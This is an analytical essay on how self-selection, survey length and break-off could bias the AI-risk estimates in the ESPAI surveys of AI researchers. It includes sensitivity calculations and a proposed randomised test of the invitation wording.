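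## Survey length and leaving after seeing the questions

People weigh the time a survey takes against their reasons to answer it. A researcher who finds the subject fascinating may accept 45 minutes of questions that a less interested colleague would refuse. If interested researchers also hold different opinions from their less interested colleagues, a longer survey can produce a more biased sample.

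In the invented example below, half of all researchers would give the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The 15-minute survey has the same response rates as the earlier worked example.

| Survey | "At least 5%" half | Other half | Response rate | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 18% | 12% | 15% | 60% |
| 45 minutes, both rates halve | 9% | 6% | 7.5% | 60% |
| 45 minutes, both rates fall by six points | 12% | 6% | 9% | 67% |
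| 45 minutes, concern offsets most of the extra time | 16% | 6% | 11% | 73% |

When the extra half hour lowers both response rates by six points, it deters the same number of people in each half. The overstatement still grows from 10 points to 17, because the same gap between the rates is now larger relative to the number of people who answer.

### Announced length and actual length

A survey's announced length can affect who starts it, and the time it actually takes can affect who finishes. Sandelin (2022), in *Effects of questionnaire length*, cites several studies that found no relationship between length and participation in web surveys when organisers said nothing about the length. Other studies found that announcing a longer time lowered the response rate. One of the earliest was Crawford, Couper and Lamias (2001), which Revilla and Hoehne (2020) also cite for this finding.

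Two experiments in Croatia separately studied who starts a web survey and who leaves after starting. Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, found that fewer people started a survey when its stated length was longer. Galesic (2006), in *Dropouts on the Web*, followed 958 unemployed people, recruited through web advertisements, after they had started a survey. She told them it would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes. She gave everyone the same questions, but told those promised 10 or 20 minutes when they had done enough and could stop. The break-off figures count people who left before that point.

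| Announced length | Started (Galesic and Bosnjak) | Left before the promised end (Galesic) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 75% | 32% |
| 20 minutes | 65% | 43% |
| 30 minutes | 62% | 53% |

The share of people who started the survey fell mostly between lengths of 10 and 20 minutes, and by only another three points between 20 and 30. Break-off rose more steadily with length. About 30% of all Galesic's respondents had left after roughly ten minutes, and much of the rise occurred because the longer surveys gave the rest more chances to leave.

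A newer experiment, reported in *Surely Shorter is Better?* (Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2025), found smaller effects. In 2021, the researchers invited 4,000 Austrian households to take a version of the European Social Survey, a large study of social attitudes. They told half that it would take 35 minutes and half that it would take 50. The response rate was 38% for the shorter version and 34% for the longer one. Among people answering online, 13% broke off the shorter version and 12% the longer one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two samples had similar mixes of age, sex, education and country of birth.

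This is good evidence that a longer survey can lose people without changing the sample's demographic make-up. But both versions were long, so people who dislike long surveys had reason to refuse either. Every household also received €5 in cash with the first letter and the promise of a €10 or €25 voucher. Hanson and colleagues did not compare respondents' interest in the subject, which can differ greatly between people of the same age and education.

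Studies of paper questionnaires disagree about how much length matters. Beebe and colleagues (2010) cite evidence from 56 trials in which the odds of response were 1.64 times as high for shorter questionnaires. At that ratio, shortening a survey with a 15% response rate would raise the rate to about 22%. But Hanson and colleagues describe a 2011 meta-analysis by Rolstad, Adler and Rydén in which greater length significantly reduced response in only six of 25 paper surveys. Small studies can miss real effects, so the two results may be compatible.

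### Whether interest makes up for length

To find out whether interest makes people tolerate a longer survey, researchers have to vary the topic and the length together. In *Compensating for low topic interest and long surveys*, Marcus, Bosnjak and colleagues (2007) varied the length of a survey and how relevant its topic was to the sample, 2,152 owners of personal websites. They also varied whether the survey offered a lottery prize and what feedback respondents would get. The response rate was 31% for the 91-item version and 19% for the 359-item version.

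For AI surveys, the combined effect that matters most is whether a relevant topic makes length less of a deterrent, but Marcus and colleagues highlight two others. A promise of personal feedback made up for a topic of low interest, and a lottery tended to attract more people only when the survey was short, though the lottery result was only marginally significant. That result is a reason for caution about using a reward to make up for length, but a chance of a prize for answering 359 questions is a much worse offer than a guaranteed $50 for a quarter of an hour.

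Given the feedback result, the organisers of ESPAI could also offer to show each respondent how their forecasts compare with those of other researchers. This might attract people with no particular interest in risk, although it would probably also appeal to people who like forecasting.

Galesic's experiment gives more direct evidence on who stays. She asked respondents to rate how interesting and how burdensome each page was. Those with above-median interest were about 40% less likely to leave at any given stage than those with below-median interest. People who later left had been slightly less interested from the beginning, averaging 3.31 out of 7 compared with 3.58 for those who stayed.

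Even so, losing the less interested people barely changed the results. Galesic compared people who left with people who finished on 173 questions with fixed answers. In the groups told the survey would take 10 or 20 minutes, their answers differed significantly on about 5% of the questions, which is what chance would produce. In the 30-minute group they differed on 8.4%, but the differences disappeared after she adjusted for demographics and incentives.

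These results are encouraging for surveys in general but less so for surveys on AI risk. Galesic asked about topics such as daily activities, finances and health. Poor and comfortable people alike can find questions about their finances dull, so there is little reason to expect interest to be related to the answers. But a researcher who finds questions about extinction dull may well think extinction unlikely. Galesic's comparison also covers only people who had started the survey, since those who refused gave no answers to compare.

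The effect of length is even harder to judge without an experiment. The Croatian review *Utjecaj dužine upitnika na anketni odziv* (on how questionnaire length affects response) notes that an interview's relevance to the people answering can make it last longer and also raises the response rate. A long survey may therefore have a good response rate because its subject attracted people, which the organisers of a risk survey want to avoid.

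### How long AI surveys take

In the first ESPAI round, in 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues kept the survey to 12 minutes, partly because they worried that researchers with strong views might be more likely to answer. By 2023 the estimated median completion time had risen to 16 minutes. Hanson and colleagues cite a study of German online panels whose members thought a survey should ideally take 10 to 15 minutes and at most 20 to 28.

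Answering all of the questions would take far longer than sixteen minutes, so each respondent gets a random selection. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks that AI might learn to do, but Grace and colleagues asked each person about only four. Respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability for each task, so each person gave 12 pairs instead of 117. The disadvantage is that each task received only about 250 estimates.

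Random selection saves respondents time, but it may not persuade more of them to answer. Hanson and colleagues describe a test in the 2017 European Values Study that compared the full questionnaire with shorter versions containing different subsets of the questions and found similar response rates. The full questionnaire normally took about an hour, so even the shorter versions may have seemed long. AI Impacts would have to offer some researchers a longer ESPAI to learn how much the survey's brevity helps its response rate.

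Response rates can be much lower for long interviews. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, invited AI researchers from NeurIPS and ICML to discuss their views on AI and the future of the field. The invitation offered money and did not mention AI safety, but one of its sample questions was about the largest benefits and risks of AI. Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5% agreed. Gates thinks those who did were friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to talk about their work, to help, or to earn the money.

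That figure is rough and from memory, and an interview differs from a survey in more than length. It requires an appointment and a conversation with a stranger, and it is hard to leave halfway through. But Gates's description illustrates how a demanding request can select people on traits, such as sociability, that may have little to do with their views on extinction risk.

### Who left the 2023 survey

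In the 2023 survey, 492 people opened the questionnaire and answered nothing, and another 128 respondents (5%) left before the end. The organisers usually cite only the 5%. Counting both groups, 620 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey (19%) did not finish it. Galesic's 2002 analysis gives an average of about 15% for web surveys that recruit people individually. ESPAI's losses look fairly ordinary by that standard, though Galesic's average may leave out people who only opened the first page.

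AI Impacts argues that few of the 492 people who left could have done so because of the questions about extinction. People could look through the first three pages of questions before the survey required an answer, and many had probably left before the third page, the only one of the three that mentioned extinction. This is plausible, since people often open a link to see how long a survey looks and then get distracted. But AI Impacts doesn't report how many of the 492 reached the third page. Half of the respondents also saw questions about more everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up, and a researcher tired of AI risk in general could have left at that point.

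The question about long-run outcomes, which mentioned extinction, was the only one that respondents couldn't skip. A respondent who rejected its premise had to answer it anyway or leave. Of the 2,704 people who answered it, 54 left afterwards. Another 74 left before answering it, and the organisers can't tell how many of them had seen the question.

People who continued also did not avoid the subject by skipping questions. On average, 96% of those who saw an opinion question answered it. The most frequently skipped question was about when AI could fully automate the job of AI researcher, and 90% of those who saw it still answered.

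AI Impacts also tests a worst case in which the 5% of respondents who left early were the least concerned of all, and the least concerned 5% of those who reached the end skipped the final question about extinction. The true medians would then be at about the 47.5th percentile of the published answers to the question about long-run outcomes and the 45th percentile of the answers to the final question, and the answer at both percentiles is still 5%.

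This calculation leaves out the 492 people who answered nothing, and including them makes the worst case slightly worse. About 58% of the 2,704 people who answered the question on long-run outcomes, or roughly 1,570 people, gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If all 566 people who opened the survey and left without answering that question would have given less than 5%, the share falls to 48% and the median drops just below 5%. But the median stays at 5% if as few as about 70 of the 566 would have given at least 5%, so their leaving could have produced the headline median only if nearly nine in ten of them would have given less.

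### Why so many left in 2022

The 2022 survey was very similar, but far fewer respondents finished it. The percentages below are shares of the people who answered at least one question.

| Stage | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered at least one question | 738 | 2,778 |
| Answered the question on long-run outcomes | 559 (76%) | 2,704 (97%) |
| Finished | 536 (73%) | 2,650 (95%) |

If the question on long-run outcomes was mandatory in 2022 as well, 179 people left before answering it and 23 left afterwards, so most of the loss came early. Grace and colleagues report the low completion rate without explaining it.

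Distaste for the word "extinction" can't easily explain why the 2022 survey lost a quarter of its sample, unless payment made the difference. The 2023 survey asked almost the same question and lost at most 74 of its 2,778 respondents over it. Respondents who expect $50 for finishing have a strong reason to continue past a question they dislike. If the 2022 respondents expected less, more of them would have left at any page they disliked, whether they objected to its subject or found it tedious.

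Difficult questions near the beginning may also explain why people left early. The 2016 survey opened by asking when machines would outperform people at every task or in every occupation, and later rounds reused most of its questions. Such questions ask for several years or probabilities and take some thought. People who answered any of them answered an average of 7.3 in the 2022 data and 6.5 in the 2023 data, even though fewer people reached the end in 2022. The 2022 survey may therefore have asked each person more of these questions, which would fit the early losses, but the evidence is weak.

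The cause matters because the share giving the extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38% as the completion rate rose. If none of the 179 people who left early in 2022 would have given it at least a 10% chance, including them would have lowered the 2022 share to 36%, and the fall would disappear. If a quarter of them would have, the share would have been 42%, and more than half of the fall would disappear. Opinion may instead have changed between the two rounds. A change in who was invited is a less likely explanation, because the 2023 respondents from the two original conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample.

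Grace and colleagues have made their anonymised data public, so anyone could investigate this further. Many of the people who left early had already said when they expected human-level AI. If their dates resembled those of people who stayed, dropout would look less selective, as it did in Galesic's study. If the dates differed, that would be a reason to treat the 2022 risk figures with more caution, though it would not prove that the people who left were less worried.

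### What low break-off says about people who never started

AI Impacts takes the low break-off rate as a sign that few researchers refuse the invitation because of the questions about extinction. But the people who reached page three had already agreed to take part and spent a few minutes on the survey, so they faced a different decision from the people reading the email. At the median length of 16 minutes, $50 works out to about $190 an hour. After four minutes, the same $50 pays for the remaining 12, or $250 an hour. A researcher might delete an email about extinction but still answer two questions about it at that rate. Tim van Erven, for example, answered the survey despite his objections.

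An invented example shows how many refusals a low break-off rate could hide. Suppose that 4,000 of 20,000 researchers object to questions about extinction. Half of these objectors recognise the survey from its email and delete the invitation, and 15% of the other 18,000 researchers start the survey. That makes 2,700 people, including 300 objectors. If the payment keeps four in five of those objectors to the end, 60 people leave, or about 2%, close to the share who left in 2023. But another 300 objectors would have started if they had not recognised the survey, so five times as many people stayed away because of the subject as left partway through.

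Half may be an implausibly high share, as the organisers could argue, since their email gave the topic only as the future of AI progress. But the low break-off rate can't by itself show that the email hid the subject.

The organisers could make break-off more informative by sending everyone the same invitation, then telling a random group on the first page that they will receive $50 whether or not they finish. People in that group would lose no money by leaving, so if only 2% or 3% of them left on reaching the question about extinction, strong distaste for it would be rare among people who start the survey. Mentioning the unconditional payment in the invitation might attract people who only want the money.

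## How much self-selection would change the reported risk figures

Nobody knows how strongly opinions on AI risk affect who answers surveys about it, but we can calculate how strong the effect would have to be to change the published results. AI Impacts has a good check on whether worried researchers answered the 2023 survey in disproportionate numbers, but no comparable check on whether dismissive researchers avoided it.

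### Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject

The check uses the survey's question about how much respondents had already thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The five possible answers were "very little" (they couldn't remember thinking about it), "a little" (it had come up in conversation a few times), "a moderate amount" (they read about it now and again), "a lot" (they had thought enough to have their own views) and "a great deal". Only 10.3% chose "a great deal".

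Grace and colleagues report that 7.6% chose "a great deal" on a similar question about when such machines would arrive. To test the headline figure, AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts. Their median probability of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. The median was 9% among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal".

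People who have discussed a subject a few times are unlikely to take a fifteen-minute survey because of it, and they probably don't recognise the organisers. If people who were already very worried about AI had raised the median to 5%, removing everyone who had thought much about the subject should lower it, but it doesn't. This is convincing evidence, and the best the organisers have, that the headline figure doesn't come from the AI safety community.

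The check doesn't depend on why the other group's median is higher. Grace and colleagues say that thinking about a topic presumably improves predictions about it, but that people may also think about it a lot because they are already concerned.

However, the check can't account for people who didn't answer. Researchers who find the idea of extinction by AI silly have little reason to think about it, so many of them would have been in the low-thought group if they had answered. Suppose the organisers invite 2,000 researchers who have hardly thought about the subject, of whom 800 would put the chance of extinction at 5% or more and 1,200 would put it lower. If 20% of the 800 and 10% of the 1,200 answer, the low-thought group will contain 160 answers of at least 5% and 120 lower ones. The group's median will then be at least 5%, although only 40% of the 2,000 would have given a figure that high.

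A median of 5% means that at least half of the low-thought respondents gave 5% or more, but it doesn't show whether that share was 51% or 65%. The larger the share, the more researchers who dismiss the risk would have to be missing from the survey for their answers to bring the median below 5%.

### Two tables that contradict each other

Grace and colleagues also compare the two groups' answers to the question on long-run outcomes, which includes the extremely bad outcome. The two tables in their appendix that report this comparison contradict each other.

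| | Thought "a little" or "very little" | Thought "a lot" or "a great deal" |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the extremely good outcome more than 10% | 68% | 41% |
| Median for the extremely good outcome | 10% | 15% |
| Gave the extremely bad outcome more than 10% | 34% | 71% |
| Median for the extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |

If a group's median is 5%, at most half of its members gave more than 5%, so 71% can't have given more than 10%. The figures for the extremely good outcome conflict as well. Swapping the two columns of percentages would fix that second conflict, but then 71% of the low-thought group would have given the bad outcome more than 10%, which that group's median of 5% also rules out.

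A rough count suggests that the percentages are wrong, not the medians. The table with the percentages puts 621 people in the low-thought group and 1,113 in the high-thought group. If 34% and 71% of them gave the extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, that makes about 1,001 people. In the whole sample, 38% of 2,704 people, or about 1,028, gave it at least 10%. That leaves at most 27 such answers among the other 970 respondents, or under 3%. Most of those 970 had presumably thought "a moderate amount", so their share should probably fall between those of the other two groups. AI Impacts also reports that people who had thought more gave "similar and somewhat higher numbers", which fits medians of 5% and 9% far better than shares of 34% and 71%.

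Anyone can resolve the conflict between the two tables using the survey's public data. Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) doesn't address it, because that paper reanalyses forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones. But his code is open for others to run their own analyses, according to AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Until someone recomputes the two tables, neither is safe to use as evidence about prior thought and the extremely bad outcome. The medians of 5% and 9% don't depend on either table, because they come from the separate questions on extinction or disempowerment.

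### How uneven the response would have to be

The calculations below start from AI Impacts' published figures, but AI Impacts did not do them. The most important figure is the share of respondents who gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. That share was 57.8% before rounding, and it has to stay above half for the median to remain at least 5%.

Out of every 100 respondents, 57.8 gave at least 5% and 42.2 gave less. If the field were really split in half, the survey could get this result only if the first half answered more often than the second, by this ratio:

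**ratio at which the median falls below 5% = 57.8 ÷ 42.2 ≈ 1.37**

At an overall response rate of 15%, that ratio means about 17.3% of the more worried half answered, compared with 12.7% of the other half. If the ratio were any larger, the true median would be below 5%. The ratio doesn't depend on the overall response rate, but the gap in percentage points does. If only 10% of researchers answered, response rates of about 11.6% and 8.4% in the two halves would be enough.

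The next table applies the same reasoning to other ratios and higher probabilities. Each column compares people who would give at least that column's probability with everyone else. The 25% column starts from Grace and colleagues' finding, in the January 2024 version of the paper, that one in ten respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance.

| How many times as likely they are to answer | True share giving at least 5% | True share giving at least 10% | True share giving at least 25% |
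|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (dismissive researchers are keener) | 63% | 43% | 12% |
| 1 (no self-selection) | 58% | 38% | 10% |
| 1.2 | 53% | 34% | 8% |
| 1.37 | 50% | 31% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 48% | 29% | 7% |
| 2 | 41% | 23% | 5% |
| 3 | 31% | 17% | 4% |

Self-selection could much more easily overturn the claim that most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance than the claim that many do. If worried researchers were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share giving at least 5% would be two in five, fewer than half but still many.

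Chance also adds a little uncertainty. With 2,704 answers, the 57.8% has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, so the critical ratio could be from about 1.27 to 1.48.

A participation ratio of 1.37 is possible, but no one has shown that it occurred. Women and researchers with at least 1,000 citations each took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate, so gaps at least this large do occur in the survey. But if opinion on extinction affects participation only through a general interest in the future of AI, its effect is much weaker, as in the earlier example where the result was off by about two points.

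If researchers were evenly split on whether to put the risk at 5% or more, a weak correlation between holding that view and answering the survey, each scored 1 for yes and 0 for no, would produce the published 57.8%. The correlation would need to be only 0.07 with a 15% response rate, or 0.19 with a 60% response rate.

Correcting for the characteristics that the organisers measured would hardly change the result. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59.0% put the risk at 5% or more, so weighting those researchers correctly would raise the overall share very slightly. Experience makes more difference. The share was 51.4% among people with at least ten years in their current field and 48.0% among those with at least twenty, the only group in the seniority comparison below half. But the median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so probably few had that much experience.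 Even if people with twenty years' experience made up 5% of respondents and should have made up 15%, the overall share would fall by only about one percentage point. The median would drop below 5% only if participation depended on opinion itself, or on something closely related to it that nobody measured.

### Other figures are more or less sensitive

One of the survey's medians could change with far less self-selection. A randomly chosen group of 661 people estimated the probability that humans' inability to control future AI systems would cause extinction or similar disempowerment. Their median was 10%, but only 51.4% of them answered 10% or higher. The median would fall below 10% if people with those higher estimates were just 1.06 times as likely to respond to the survey as the rest. Even without self-selection, a sample of 661 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so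 the true median could be below 10%.

The mean of 9% for the extremely bad outcome would change more gradually than the median. Suppose that respondents who gave less than 5% gave 1% on average, so those who gave 5% or more averaged almost 15%. If the higher group were 1.37 times as likely to answer the survey, the true mean would be about 8%. If they were twice as likely, it would be between 6% and 7%. It could be lower if the most worried people in the higher group were also the most likely to answer. Still, moderate self-selection would lower the mean by one or two percentage points, while the median could drop to the next lower answer that respondents gave.

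A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues used the same five outcomes as ESPAI but found a lower median for the extremely bad outcome, 2% compared with 5% in the ESPAI rounds before and after. Opinion could have dipped and recovered, but differences in the questionnaires or in who answered seem at least as likely to explain the gap. The comparison doesn't show which survey was closer to the truth.

### How many dismissive refusals it would take

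The ratio represents self-selection as a general tendency. Critics also describe a specific group of dismissive researchers who refuse any survey of this kind. AI Impacts said the effect on the results would be small even if such people made up 10% of non-respondents.

Suppose that 10% of the 2023 non-respondents were refusers who would all have given the extremely bad outcome less than 5%, and that the other 90% had the same opinions as the respondents. Non-respondents were 85% of the researchers contacted, so the refusers would be 8.5% of the total. The true share giving at least 5% would be:

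**57.8% × (1 − 0.85 × 0.10) ≈ 52.9%**

AI Impacts is right that this wouldn't change the median, but it would cut the published share's margin above one half by almost two-thirds. The median would fall below 5% if refusers made up about 16% of non-respondents, or roughly 2,500 people, which is nearly as many as the 2,778 who answered.

The assumption that every refuser would have given less than 5% is a strong one. Some people who object to the survey may still see a danger, like the non-respondent in 2024 who was concerned about systemic problems. If a fifth of refusers would have given at least 5%, refusers would have to make up about 24% of non-respondents to bring the median down.

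A smaller group of refusers would bring the median below 5% if worried researchers were also slightly more likely than average to answer. With refusers at 10% of non-respondents, this would happen if, among everyone else, people who would give at least 5% were about 1.14 times as likely to answer as people who wouldn't. Both effects would be modest, and neither would show up clearly in the checks AI Impacts has made.

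About 1,563 people gave at least 5%, which is 8.5% of the 18,459 working addresses. The true share for the whole list could be as low as 8.5%, if none of the people whose answers are missing would have given at least 5%, or as high as 94%, if all of them would have. Both extremes are implausible, but any narrower range depends on a judgment about the people who didn't answer.

The lower limit still matters for one of AI Impacts' stated purposes. AI Impacts says people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and that the survey disproves this. It does, regardless of who didn't respond, because more than 1,500 authors from leading venues gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

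### A randomised test of the wording

An experiment could replace part of this guesswork. AI Impacts could send two versions of the invitation to random halves of a list of 20,000 researchers. The neutral version could describe a survey on "the future of AI progress", as in 2023. The other could add that the survey asks whether advanced AI might cause human extinction. The difference should appear in both the subject line and the body.

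The organisers should keep the payment, sponsors' names, stated length and reminders identical, and send both versions at the same time, unlike in Grace's 2022 trial of logos. They should also publish their planned analysis in advance, as they did for the 2023 survey.

They already know how to run such an experiment, because they randomly assigned the $50 offer in 2023. But that pilot had only about 1,000 people in each group. At a 15% response rate, this gives about 150 respondents per version, enough to detect a difference of about 16 points in the share giving at least 5%. With 10,000 invitations per version, there would be about 1,500 respondents in each group. By the same standards as in the calculation for logos, the test could detect a much smaller gap:

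**smallest gap usually detected = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,500) ≈ 5 percentage points**

If the response rate were 10%, as in 2024, each version would have about 1,000 respondents and the smallest detectable gap would be about six points.

A test that can detect a five-point difference is precise enough to be useful. If 58% of the neutral group put the risk at 5% or more, the test would usually detect a rise to 63% in the group that saw extinction mentioned. Mentioning extinction would cause that rise if it made worried researchers about 1.25 times as likely to answer, relative to the rest. If it made them 1.37 times as likely, the share would rise to about 65%, and the test would almost certainly detect it.

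The organisers should also compare how much the two groups had already thought about the topic. With 1,500 respondents per version, they could usually detect a rise in the share choosing "a great deal" from 10% to just over 13%. They could also detect a difference of about 1.4 points in the response rate, but this is the least useful comparison for judging bias.

| Response rate with the risk wording | Answers on risk | Prior thought | Most likely explanation |
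|---|---|---|---|
| About the same | About the same | About the same | The wording has little effect, or both groups had guessed the subject |
| About the same | Higher | Higher | Worried researchers replace dismissive ones |
| Lower | About the same | About the same | The subject puts people off whatever their opinion |
| Higher | About the same | Higher | The subject attracts interested people who are no more worried than the rest |
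| About the same | Higher | About the same | The wording changes what people say, or attracts worried people who haven't thought about it much |

The last row is a problem because an email about extinction could make the same person give a higher figure. The organisers could reduce this problem by showing both groups the same first page, before they agree to take part, saying that the survey asks about extinction. Everyone would then have read about it before answering, so any remaining difference would come mainly from who took part. Some people in the neutral group might leave on reaching that page, but the organisers could count them.

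If the risk wording produced higher figures, this would show that naming the subject attracts worried researchers or puts off dismissive ones, and would support the organisers' choice of a neutral invitation. The neutral invitation could still be biased. If it gave 58% and the risk wording gave 65%, the true share could be 58%, or it could be 50% if the neutral wording also attracted worried researchers, but less strongly.

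### People who would refuse both invitations

The test would miss anyone who refuses both versions. Suppose that 1,350 of the 10,000 researchers in each group delete any email from AI Impacts, and that all of them would give the extremely bad outcome a less than 5% chance. The other 8,650 answer at a rate of 17.3% whichever version they get, which makes about 1,500 respondents per group. In both groups, 58% of respondents give at least 5%, so the experiment finds no difference, even though the true share among all 10,000 researchers is 50%.

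To reach some of these people, the organisers would have to change more than the description. AI Impacts suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 and estimating the effect. Suppose the field is evenly split, and an offer of $500 raises the response rate from 17.3% to 42% in one half and from 12.7% to 38% in the other. The reported share would fall from about 58% to between 52% and 53%. The organisers would need about 940 respondents at the $500 rate, costing roughly $470,000, to have a good chance of detecting that fall against the 2,704 ordinary answers. AI Impacts describes its existing payments as about $100,000.

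A large payment might still fail to persuade the people whose answers matter most. Someone who finds the subject boring may answer for $500, but someone who thinks the survey helps spread a false alarm may refuse any amount, and may find a large offer suspicious.

It might be cheaper to put the question in someone else's survey. An AI conference could survey its authors about peer review and include the question on long-run outcomes near the end. The first page would have to mention that question, again for consent, but few people would choose whether to open the survey based on their views on extinction, and AI Impacts' name would not be on the email. If the authors who answered gave the extremely bad outcome about the same probabilities as ESPAI's respondents did, it would be much harder to argue that ESPAI had missed a large group of dismissive researchers. If they gave much lower probabilities,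 the organisers would have their first direct estimate of how far self-selection had raised the published figures.
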